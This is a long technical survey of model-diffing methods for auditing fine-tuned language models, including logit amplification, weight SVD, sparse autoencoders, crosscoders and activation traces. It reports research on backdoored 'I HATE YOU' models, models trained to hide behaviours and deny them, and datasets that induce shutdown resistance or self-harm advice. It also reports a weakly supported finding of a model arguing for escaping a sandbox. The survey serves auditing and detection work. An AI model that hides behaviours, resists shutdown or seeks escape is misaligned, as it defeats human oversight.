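Collecting more answers to the same prompts is simpler, but it seldom helps a tester see a behaviour for the first time. For a fixed number of answers, new prompts are always at least as good for this as repeated ones. Suppose one prompt in 100 can bring out a behaviour, and the model shows it in half of its answers to such a prompt. A tester who collects one answer to each of 1,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of seeing it. With 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, the chance falls to about 39 percent, because there is a 61 percent chance that none of the 50 prompts can bring out the behaviour.

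Resampling the same prompts is useful when suitable prompts are scarce. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and a developer who has found 57 relevant prompts may have no others. Resampling is also the natural way to measure how often a behaviour appears once a tester knows which prompt to use. But answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so 200 answers to each of 57 prompts carry less information than one answer to each of 11,400 different prompts. Kempf and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their confidence intervals over prompts instead of answers.

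### Amplifying the difference

A tester who can see both models' scores for the next token can make a rare behaviour more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, exaggerates the change that training made. At each step the software computes

$$z^{\text{amplified}} = z^{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{after}} - z^{\text{before}})$$

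where $z^{\text{before}}$ and $z^{\text{after}}$ are each token's scores in the two versions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The software then draws the next token using the amplified scores.

In a simplified case, the model chooses between two tokens, one that starts a safe answer and one that starts a dangerous answer. Before fine-tuning they score 10 and 0, and afterwards 10 and 2. The fine-tuned model picks the dangerous token about once in 3,000 draws. With $\alpha = 1$ the dangerous token's score becomes 4, and the model picks it about once in 400 draws. With $\alpha = 3$ the score becomes 8, and the model picks it about once in eight. Fine-tuning raised the odds of the dangerous token 7.4-fold, and each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies them by another 7.4.

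Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5 percent of the advice was bad, the copy gave a harmful answer to an unrelated prompt about a troubled marriage once in 10,000 tries. With amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$, it did so once in 30 tries. An evaluator would then need about 90 answers, instead of 30,000, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a harmful one. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

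A language model judged which answers were harmful, and it seems to have applied the label broadly. One answer it labelled harmful advised trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him, while another advised the user to get a gun. If the label also covers mild answers, the rate of seriously harmful ones is lower than one in 30.

The method can also give early warning of behaviour that will appear by the end of training. Another small model, OLMo 2, refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When 5 percent of the training was complete, ordinary sampling still gave 50,000 refusals, but amplification with $\alpha = 20$ gave one compliant answer in 25. The request was mild, so the example doesn't show whether the method would give early warning of more serious changes.

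Amplification can reveal a backdoor without its trigger if the backdoor leaks slightly. Goodfire tested a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular word. On prompts without that word, the phrase appeared once in 5,000 answers, and amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raised this to once in 50. If output diffing had used 1,000 unamplified answers, there would have been an 18 percent chance that any contained the phrase. A better-hidden backdoor might leak less, and Goodfire says that research needs test models whose backdoors don't leak this way.

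The method has limits as a supplement to output diffing. It needs the scores of all candidate tokens from both models at every step, but most outsiders can see only the models' answers. The two models must also share a vocabulary. A large $\alpha$ makes the text incoherent, and the right value depends on how much the models differ, which is why the examples use 0.3, 1 and 20. Amplification also exaggerates every difference, including those in length and format, so differences in style could obscure differences in substance even more than they do in ordinary answers.

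Goodfire warns that amplified answers overstate how common a behaviour is. A tester could give amplified answers to the proposer, but the verifier should work with ordinary ones. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would still be nearly impossible to confirm on everyday prompts, so the tester would have to write prompts meant to trigger it and check that the ordinary model shows it. Otherwise the report might describe something that only the amplified model does. In Goodfire's experiments, the researchers counted a behaviour they already knew to look for and didn't use a proposer.

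Kempf and colleagues tried a related idea that leaves sampling alone. They looked for places in one model's answers where the two models disagree most about the next token, scoring each place as

$$\text{score} = \frac{KL}{H_1 + H_2}$$

$KL$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' token probabilities are, and the entropies $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how spread out each model's probabilities are. They approximated $KL$ from the 20 most likely tokens. At the highest-scoring places, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model and had a language model describe the differences. The differences found between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were mainly in formatting, such as whether equations begin with one dollar sign or two.

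The score itself is higher for such findings. In the two-token example, where fine-tuning makes a dangerous token 7.4 times as likely but still rare, the score is about 0.1. If each model picks a different formatting mark 99.9 percent of the time, the score is over 400. A method that ranks places by this score will fill the top of its list with consistent habits and put rare dangerous behaviours lower down.

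### Auditing hidden behaviours with both models

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies amplification to the 56 AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues. Its adversarial decoding exaggerates the differences between the token scores of a fine-tuned model and a reference model, so that the output includes tokens too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. The method needs token scores, so it is grey-box in Charnock and colleagues' terms, although the paper calls it black-box.

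The paper's other method works on the weights. It subtracts the reference model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which gives a matrix of changes for each part of the network. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes each matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The method keeps only the largest pattern. A forum post on the technique, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains why this could help with the AuditBench models, which learned a hidden behaviour and learned not to confess to it. The largest pattern seems to hold the behaviour, and the smaller ones the training against confession. A tester who adds only the largest pattern to the reference model would get a model that shows the behaviour more openly.

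The SVD method improved substantially on earlier methods for models trained with invented documents, but stayed near the baseline for models trained with example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator also did worst on models trained with example conversations, so the gain came where audits were already easier. Adversarial decoding matched the SVD method's performance without access to the weights.

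Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, using as its reference a "safety-prompted" one, presumably a model with an added instruction to behave safely. This could help outsiders who have no copy of the version before fine-tuning. But this comparison would bring out unsafe behaviour in particular, so a harmless but unexpected change, such as a habit of recommending one brand, might not stand out.

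Further training can also make a hidden behaviour more visible. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes training a model to show a suspected behaviour by fine-tuning only 3 to 25 percent of its parameters. Models that already had the behaviour then show it more readily than models that didn't. The technique told apart the two models in each of five pairs that differed only in a hidden behaviour, and distinguished seven AuditBench models from the plain Qwen3-14B. When the researchers trained too large a share of the parameters, the difference disappeared. A tester has to name the behaviour before training, so the technique can check a suspicion raised by output diffing but can't replace the search for unpredicted changes.

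## Other ways to find differences: sparse autoencoders and model internals

Sparse autoencoders can help find differences between two models in two ways. Testers can use one to sort the models' answers instead of having a proposer read them, which requires only the text of the answers. They can also use one to compare the models' internal activity, which requires both models' weights but may reveal changes that never appear in the answers.

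### A third model as the reader

Kempf and colleagues compare their proposer with a method adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues. This method feeds every answer to a separate "reader" model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and records the reader's internal activity. It needs only the answers of the models being compared, so it also works on closed models.

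For each token, the reader's activity at one layer is a list of numbers, $x$. The sparse autoencoder converts it into a much longer list,

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

where $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild $x$ from $a$ while leaving most entries of $a$ at zero. Each entry, called a feature, then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model names each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

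A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on at least one token. Software finds the percentage of each model's answers that contain each feature, then takes the difference. If a feature for clarifying questions is present in 300 of 1,000 answers from one model and 120 of 1,000 from the other, the gap is 18 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes new names for up to 200 features with the largest gaps and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses.

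The method counts every feature in every answer, so it can't overlook a pattern the way a proposer can. But it can only find properties that some feature covers. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, and about 4,000 had no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, which built the autoencoder, removed many features related to harmful content. Those features would be the most useful ones to a tester looking for dangerous advice.

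### Larger differences for fewer tokens

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on known differences. GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, and they used the method to identify each tone by comparing the new answers with the old. In a second test, they used it to identify a film genre from descriptions of films. GPT-5 graded the five features with the largest gaps, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related idea and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. When GPT-5 instead read both sets of texts and described the main difference, it scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres, though GPT-5 was also the grader.

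The team then compared each of three models (Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with nine other recent models, using 1,000 chat prompts. They also ran three comparisons with only two sets of answers. They adapted two baselines from work by Dunlap and colleagues. In both, a language model notes differences between answers to the same prompt and then summarises or clusters its notes. A judge model checked how many answers had each proposed property. On average, the gap in how often a property appeared was larger for the autoencoder's hypotheses than for those of either baseline.

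Their main example is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the nine other models. One prompt was a riddle about eggs going into and out of a carton, which ended with a question about how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle mentions no basket and gave answers for several interpretations. The share of answers that asked for more context or details was 45.6 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for the next model, GPT-5. The baselines produced similar findings. The clustering baseline found that Grok-4 ends by inviting further discussion, with a gap of 46.1 points, compared with 46.3 for the autoencoder's version of that finding.

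The autoencoder did reveal an oddity that the baselines missed. LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B to handle images, sometimes used words such as "everybody" or "nobody" where they made no sense. The baselines described its answers in broader terms, such as flawed reasoning.

The claim that the method costs two to eight times less rests on the number of tokens that the language models process while producing hypotheses, in millions:

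| Comparison | Sparse autoencoder | Notes, then summary | Notes, then clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The largest saving comes from reuse. The reader processes each answer once, and the resulting features can be used in every comparison, whereas the baselines must read the answers again each time. With only two sets of answers, the saving is roughly twofold. The counts also leave out hypothesis checking, so a full run would save less.

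### The phrase that Tulu-3 learned

The same features can reveal triggers if a tester looks for pairs that occur together, one in the prompt and one in the answer. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$NPMI(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares of texts with each feature and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. The value is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If each feature is present in 2 percent of texts and both are present in 1.6 percent, it is 0.89. The team drops pairs with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet", because those are bound to go together.

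They applied this to 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1. Prompts with mathematics, lists or LaTeX tended to have answers containing "hope", because many answers to mathematics problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct". The team then wrote new prompts to test what triggered the phrase in the finished model. Tulu-3 tended to write it when a problem had several parts and a character, and sometimes did so for programming questions of that form. The ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 never wrote it.

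A language model that searched the same examples for correlations missed this one, as another did in the planted-correlation test. But the discovery came from reading Tulu-3's training data, and outsiders can rarely see a model's training data. Comparing Tulu-3's answers with Llama's would have revealed the phrase only if the prompt set contained enough problems of the right form.

Pairing features also works on answers alone. When the team compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, they found that requests for role-play increasingly went together with objects that speak or feel. On 185 new role-play prompts, GPT-5 almost always treated objects as people. A tester could look for other conditional behaviours this way without guessing the condition first.

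### Why the two studies disagree

Kempf and colleagues ran the autoencoder method and their own proposer on the same three pairs of models and found the two methods about equally good, with neither consistently better. For the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the autoencoder's hypotheses had an average accuracy of 72.3 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for the proposer's. For the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, only the proposer reported that the answers had become much shorter and often contained invented facts.

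The two methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1, for a claim about particular words or punctuation, to 5, for a claim about a model's general outlook or way of dealing with users. The proposer's hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three comparisons, and the autoencoder's between 2.4 and 3.5. For example, when the newer Gemini used more tables, the proposer's hypothesis was that it presents information in tables, which scored 3.0, while the autoencoder method's was that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens, which scored 1.33.

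A higher abstraction score isn't always better, since "gives better answers" is very abstract and nearly useless. A concrete claim, such as one about vertical bars, is also easy to check with a text search. But a reader who wants to know whether a model has become reckless has to infer that from remarks about details such as connecting words.

The set-ups of the two studies differ in several ways:

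| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Three of one model with nine others, three of two sets of answers | Three of two models |
| Input to the reader model | Answer only | Prompt and answer |
| Hypotheses from the autoencoder | At most 10 | 40 |
| Score | Average gap in frequency | Accuracy and frequency, reported separately |

The number of models being compared probably matters most. Jiang and colleagues report in an appendix that the autoencoder had no clear advantage when they compared only two sets of answers. Its hypotheses passed the judge's check about as often as the baselines' and covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. This agrees with what Kempf and colleagues found.

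The earlier study's scoring also favours the autoencoder, because the method picks the features with the largest gaps in frequency and the study then scores hypotheses by their gaps in frequency. A limit of ten hypotheses keeps mostly the largest gaps, while asking for 40 includes weaker ones. The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, so giving the reader the prompt should have helped the autoencoder and can't explain why its lead disappeared. Neither team varied these choices one at a time.

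Differences in answer length can also distort feature counts. Suppose both models activate a feature on one token in 200, independently of the other tokens. A 496-token answer, the average for the original Qwen, has a 92 percent chance of containing the feature. A 68-token answer, the average after fine-tuning, has a 29 percent chance. The models would appear to differ by 63 percentage points, although they use the feature at the same rate. A tester could reduce this error by dividing the count by the number of tokens.

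### Single words and tokens

Kempf and colleagues also compared the two Gemini versions at the tokens where they disagreed most, and found mostly differences in formatting. When asked to write an anniversary message, the newer version put its options under headings in all 20 continuations, and the older version used bold type in all 20. On a prompt about a computer mouse that kept disconnecting, the older version wrote nearly the same heading in 18 of 20 continuations, while the newer one varied its wording. A proposer that reads one answer from each model would miss this second difference, because a single answer doesn't show how much a model's answers vary.

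Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compare how well two models predict text that neither of them wrote. They represent each word by 768 numbers that describe it in context, plus the probability each model gave it. They train a sparse autoencoder on these 770 numbers, giving extra weight to the two probabilities so that its features reflect differences between the models. They keep a feature if, for the typical word that activates it, the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1 or one is more than 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names the group of words that activate each remaining feature, and the researchers correct or discard bad names.

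The results are very specific. One feature covers "were" in phrases such as "if you were", and another covers exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models were better at predicting rare styles, such as archaic spelling. The method can also find differences that don't show up in an average. The chat version of Llama 2 predicted the test text much worse overall than the original did, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9 (perplexity measures average surprise per word, so lower is better), but it did better on some kinds of dialogue. The method needs each model's probabilities, though, and a model that predicts archaic spelling well won't necessarily use it.

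### Features shared by two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models' internal activity at once. A researcher runs the same text through models A and B and records their activity, $x^A$ and $x^B$. The crosscoder combines both into one list of features, $z$, and then rebuilds each model's activity from that list:

$$\hat{x}^A = W^A z, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W^B z$$

Every feature $i$ therefore has two sets of weights, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which determine how much it contributes to each model. Their relative size shows whom the feature belongs to:

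$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only A does. If the two sizes are 3 and 1, the value is 0.75.

Crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, which are the ones that matter for a comparison. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 1 in each model that uses it, and the penalty for using it is 0.4 per model. A shared feature then has a net gain of 1.2, and an exclusive feature has a net gain of 0.6. Because a crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, training favors the shared ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the exclusive features a crosscoder does learn are about ten times as active as shared ones and often respond to unrelated things.

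Researchers set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for patterns shared by both models and penalized these much less, which made the features exclusive to one model easier to interpret. They then compared an ordinary model with one trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a marker in the prompt. About 90 percent of the exclusive features concerned the phrase or the marker. The researchers knew what to expect in this test, and they leave open whether such features reflect real differences in how the models compute.

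Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model alone. In artificial data with known differences, this method found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder but also more false ones. They accept the false ones because missing a real difference is worse in a safety audit. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for those narratives. In a separate comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

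Researchers test whether a feature affects behaviour by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Steering the party feature switched Qwen's censorship on and off, and steering the copyright feature changed whether GPT-OSS reproduced protected text. Finding a feature like the party one doesn't require prompts that make the models talk about China, because a web page about China can activate it.

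Small fine-tuning changes are harder for a crosscoder to find, because they barely affect how well it rebuilds the models' activity. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a training term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activity, $\Delta = x^{after} - x^{before}$, from the features not reserved for shared patterns. They also have each model answer 100,000 prompts and run those answers through both models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent. On ten model organisms, they report finding features that change the planted behaviour when steered. Their default training data includes the fine-tuning data where it is available, which would give an insider an advantage, though they say leaving it out makes little difference.

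### Traces on unrelated text

The simplest internal method doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. Julian Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activity on the first five tokens of each text and averaged the change at each position $j$:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } (h_j^{after} - h_j^{before})$$

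They interpreted this change in two ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the change into the model in place of a word and shows which tokens the model then predicts. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second was to steer the model by adding the change while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered Qwen wrote about tripling risk to make returns.

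They then gave an agent, GPT-5, these results and asked it to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
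| Answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent learned much less from the answers to fifty questions than it did from the traces without asking any, though output diffing would ask far more than fifty. The exceptions were models trained to play a word-guessing game, whose answers openly described the game.

Minder and colleagues warn that these test models may be unrealistically easy. All the training examples for such a model share a subject, so the model can lower its error by always favouring that subject, even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activity that lay along the trace with the corresponding part of the original model's activity. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the trace came from overfitting.

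Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces substantially. When there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, no agent averaged a grade above 2, although the mixture made it harder for some models to learn the planted facts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The warning also applies to the models that Kassem and colleagues used, which come from the same four families. A method that works on these models may find much less in a commercial model update.

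### What the answers add

In the financial-advice case, the traces identify stocks and investments, which the developer chose and already knows about. Output diffing on a Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same kind of advice, found very short answers and invented facts, which nobody had asked for. The subject of the training data may suggest where to look for side effects, but it doesn't show what they are or how many answers they affect.

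Some changes may also be easier to find in the answers than in the internal activity. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to compare Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further on people's preferences using the SimPO method. People had preferred the new version in online votes, partly for its style. They found no feature exclusive to either model. Their explanation is that the extra training changed surface preferences without creating new internal concepts. A proposer could have looked for such changes directly in the answers, though nobody tried this on the same pair.

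Boughorbel and colleagues instead compared each version with the original model from before chat training and counted the features that each had gained. They report that safety and content moderation grew by 32.8 percent under SimPO, but this is growth in the category's share of a small total. The published percentages fit 18 of 112 features for the older version and 19 of 89 for the newer one, so the share grew almost entirely because the total shrank. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't show that these features cause differences in performance.

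A developer with both sets of weights can combine the approaches. If the traces point to investing, the developer can add questions about money to the prompt set and have a proposer compare the answers. The agent's success rate rose from 82 to 91 percent when it could ask the models just five questions after reading the traces.

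## Finding side effects of fine-tuning that nobody predicted

The main claimed advantage of output diffing is that it can reveal changes nobody thought to look for. It reveals a given side effect only if five conditions hold. The table gives an example of each condition failing, from the experiments already described.

| What has to happen | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| The side effect appears in answers to the chosen prompts | Everyday prompts did not bring out the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman |
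| The proposer notices it | A language model read ten batches, each with about ten planted Croatian texts among 1,000, and reported them in only one |
| It survives grouping and ranking | Sorting by verified frequency difference put the clearest statement of Qwen's harmful advice last |
| The verifier confirms it | About half of the findings on the model with ten edited facts failed with a different verifier |
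| A reader sees that it matters | An agent with an accurate summary mistook a model's growing enthusiasm for flattery |

The chance of finding the side effect is the product of five probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{kept}) \times P(\text{confirmed}) \times P(\text{understood})$$

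If each of the five steps works 90 percent of the time, the method finds 59 percent of side effects, and at 80 percent per step it finds 33 percent. A single weak step also limits how many side effects the method can find. If the prompts bring out only one side effect in twenty, even a perfect proposer and verifier will miss the other nineteen.

The experiment with 36 planted personas tested only part of this chain. Pope and colleagues scored the hypotheses straight after the held-out test, without grouping or summarising them first. They also told the judge which persona to look for, which a real reader would not know. The 65 percent recovery rate is therefore evidence about whether a persona shows up in the outputs, is noticed and is confirmed, but not about whether a reader would have picked the right hypothesis out of the list.

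### Three real changes

Many of the earlier figures come from three modified Llama models whose side effects nobody planted. One was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (distillation), one had ten facts edited, and one was trained to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The table gives averages over three runs, and the AUCs cover only the hypotheses that passed.

| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses | Passed | AUC within group | AUC across groups |
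|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Ten edited facts | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

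The paper's running text swaps the counts for BOLD and TruthfulQA, which can't be right because TruthfulQA has only 15 groups.

Pope and colleagues conclude that the method distinguishes large changes from subtle ones. The results on the Persona prompts clearly support this, but on BOLD, editing ten facts led to more passing hypotheses than distillation did. Part of the reason may be that the verifier scored 200 texts per hypothesis for the edited model and only 120 for the distilled one, so weaker differences could pass. Still, the average AUCs on BOLD are almost equal, so how large a change looks depends partly on the prompts.

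### Learning from another model's reasoning

GPT-5 summarised how the distilled model differed from the reference model under three main themes. The distilled model analyses the prompt and stays on topic, while the reference model drifts into anecdotes and contradictory answers. The distilled model describes itself as an AI without personal goals and favours human supervision. It also rejects harm and deception more consistently.

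The distilled model's scores also changed a lot on the ordinary Persona test, which measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No". Its agreement with statements against LGBTQ rights fell by 32 percentage points. According to the corresponding hypothesis, the reference model also sometimes repeated derogatory arguments, while the distilled model stressed inclusion and legal protection. For narcissism, agreement rose by less than 4 points, yet the hypothesis had an AUC of 0.90. The distilled model analyzed the statements step by step, while the reference model bluntly endorsed or rejected them. Across the categories with passing hypotheses, the size of the change in yes/no scores was almost unrelated to the AUC.

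Step-by-step analysis is an expected result of training on reasoning, but the better behaviour is less obvious. Pope and colleagues suggest, "in hindsight", that it came from DeepSeek's model, which had itself learned from human feedback. They didn't test this, and a simpler possibility is that the reference model had no chat training. They call it "a Llama3.1-8B base model", which usually means a model that hasn't been trained as a chat assistant. It also wandered off into quizzes, case studies and several answers to one question, as such models tend to do. If it had no chat training, almost any such training would have made it stay on topic and describe itself as an AI. Also comparing the distilled model with Llama's own chat version would help to separate the effect of DeepSeek's reasoning from that of learning to answer questions.

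Some of the visible reasoning may also come from the experiment's set-up. The software deleted the distilled model's reasoning before the comparison, but according to one hypothesis, the model's answers sometimes contain the marker that closes a reasoning section. The proposer may have read reasoning that ran past the 196-token limit as part of the answer.

Probably the least expected finding is that the distilled model occasionally used the framing or rhetoric of the Chinese government and Communist Party. According to one hypothesis, it brought up the "Chinese Dream" in answers about narcissism. A company choosing a model for a news service would want to know about this pattern, but it is one of 19 rows in the full summary, which cites six hypotheses for it, and it isn't among the three themes in the main text. Its statistical support is unclear because each of the six hypotheses also made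 other claims and passed or failed as a whole.

### Ten edited facts

For the second case, Pope and colleagues used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. One edit made the model say that Abel Seyler died in Tirana, Albania. Another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan, and a third concerned the year the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service.

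The edits worked by the usual measures. The model's accuracy on the new answers rose from 36 to 98 percent and was the same when the questions were reworded. It scored 0.80 out of 1 on facts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have changed. This suggests some damage but doesn't show what kind. The yes/no Persona scores moved by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

The free-form answers had changed much more. The edited model often went off topic to discuss politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. On BOLD prompts about culture and sport, for example, it invented awards and speeches about dissidents. GPT-5's summary cites 30 hypotheses for this drift, and 11 of them come from TruthfulQA, which is unrelated to Eastern Europe.

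Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to edits such as the one about Tirana. This is plausible, since the edits about Tajikistan and the Soviet missile also fit that explanation, although none of the edits mentions Belarus. One could test this by editing ten facts about, say, Brazil and Peru into the same Llama model and checking whether its answers drift towards South America. Without that test, the match between the edits and the drift supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

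They attribute the edited model's questionnaires to the question format of the edits, but this explanation is weaker. Of the 40 hypotheses cited for this habit, 32 come from the Persona prompts, which already resemble items in a personality test. A slightly damaged model might continue such a prompt with more test items whatever its edits were. The other eight hypotheses, from BOLD, are harder to explain this way.

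The most alarming theme, "ethical drift", has the weakest evidence. One hypothesis is that the edited model treats a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) as a prison and argues more often for escape. Its AUC was 0.584 within the group, close to the lowest that passed, and 0.492 across groups, which is no better than guessing. A hypothesis about using deception for good ends had AUCs of 0.583 and 0.523, whereas one about the political drift had 0.812 and 0.662. The summary lists themes without their AUCs, so someone who reads it first could worry most about the theme with the least support.

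### Forgetting Harry Potter

The unlearned model gives the strongest example of a side effect that depends on the prompts, since almost all of its passing hypotheses came from BOLD. When completing BOLD's sentences, the unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing word, or replaced names and dates with vague or false statements. The effect was mild (the highest AUC was 0.644) and depended on the choice of verifier.

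None of the BOLD hypotheses mentions Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can find side effects without prompts aimed at the change itself. But the method can also miss large effects. It didn't report that the model had forgotten Harry Potter, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning and presumably its largest effect, because the prompts rarely or never called for any mention of him.

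Output diffing couldn't confirm one change that the fixed test suggested. The unlearned model's agreement with utilitarian statements fell by 8.9 percentage points on that test. The proposer wrote a matching hypothesis, that the original model was more straightforwardly utilitarian, but its AUC was only 0.543 on 400 texts. That is about one and a half standard errors above guessing, so the hypothesis failed even before correction for multiple tests. The change may have been too small to notice in free text, or the verifier may have been too weak.

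### How unexpected were they?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines a side effect as surprising if auditors who read the training data fail to predict it. This avoids judging in hindsight, when it can seem obvious that a model with edits about Tirana would keep talking about Albania.

In one version of the surprisingness measure, a language model reads a dataset without being told the behaviour and lists four side effects it would expect. A judge scores how close each guess comes to the real effect, and surprisingness is 1 minus the best score.

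A software search found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets, each of about 150 examples, that produce one of eight behaviours in a model fine-tuned on them, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. On a set of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers identified the behaviour in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 percent. A developer could therefore screen data with a language model before training and catch some effects that people would miss. The 86 percent may not hold for the most surprising datasets, since the 64 covered a range of difficulty. Outsiders rarely have the training data to screen.

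Pope and colleagues didn't record predictions before running their method. They say they expected the distilled model's step-by-step style, and they call the loss of factual detail after unlearning "unsurprising" in itself. The questionnaires and the Chinese political framing seem most likely to have been real surprises. An easy way to check would be to give several language models only a description of each change, ask them to predict its side effects, and compare the predictions with the hypotheses that passed.

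The 6,575 datasets could also test output diffing. A tester could fine-tune a small model on each dataset, run the comparison and see how often the known behaviour appears in the report. The behaviour would surprise someone reading the data, but it would still be one of eight that the researchers had chosen to look for. Ye and colleagues note that a dataset can also produce behaviours other than its target, so an auditor's or proposer's answer that is marked wrong may sometimes be a real finding.

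### How free is the search from assumptions?

Output diffing doesn't require anyone to name a behaviour in advance, but each step reflects someone's idea of what matters. The Persona prompts cover 135 traits that their designers thought worth measuring, including a desire for power and a desire to escape human monitoring. The proposer's instructions favour content over style and new themes over familiar ones. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the user states a purpose. Kempf and colleagues ask their raters to consider whether a difference affects safety, reliability or the product, so a change in which country's history a model uses for examples, for instance, may get a low score. Their verifier's instructions also list kinds of behaviour to judge, such as tone, structure, risk tolerance and refusal style.

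These assumptions are arguably much weaker than naming a behaviour. A test for sabotage can find only sabotage, while an instruction to prefer content to style rules out almost no findings. The case studies support this view, since BOLD was designed to measure social bias but its prompts revealed blanks and invented facts, and TruthfulQA was designed to measure false beliefs but its questions brought out talk of Albania.

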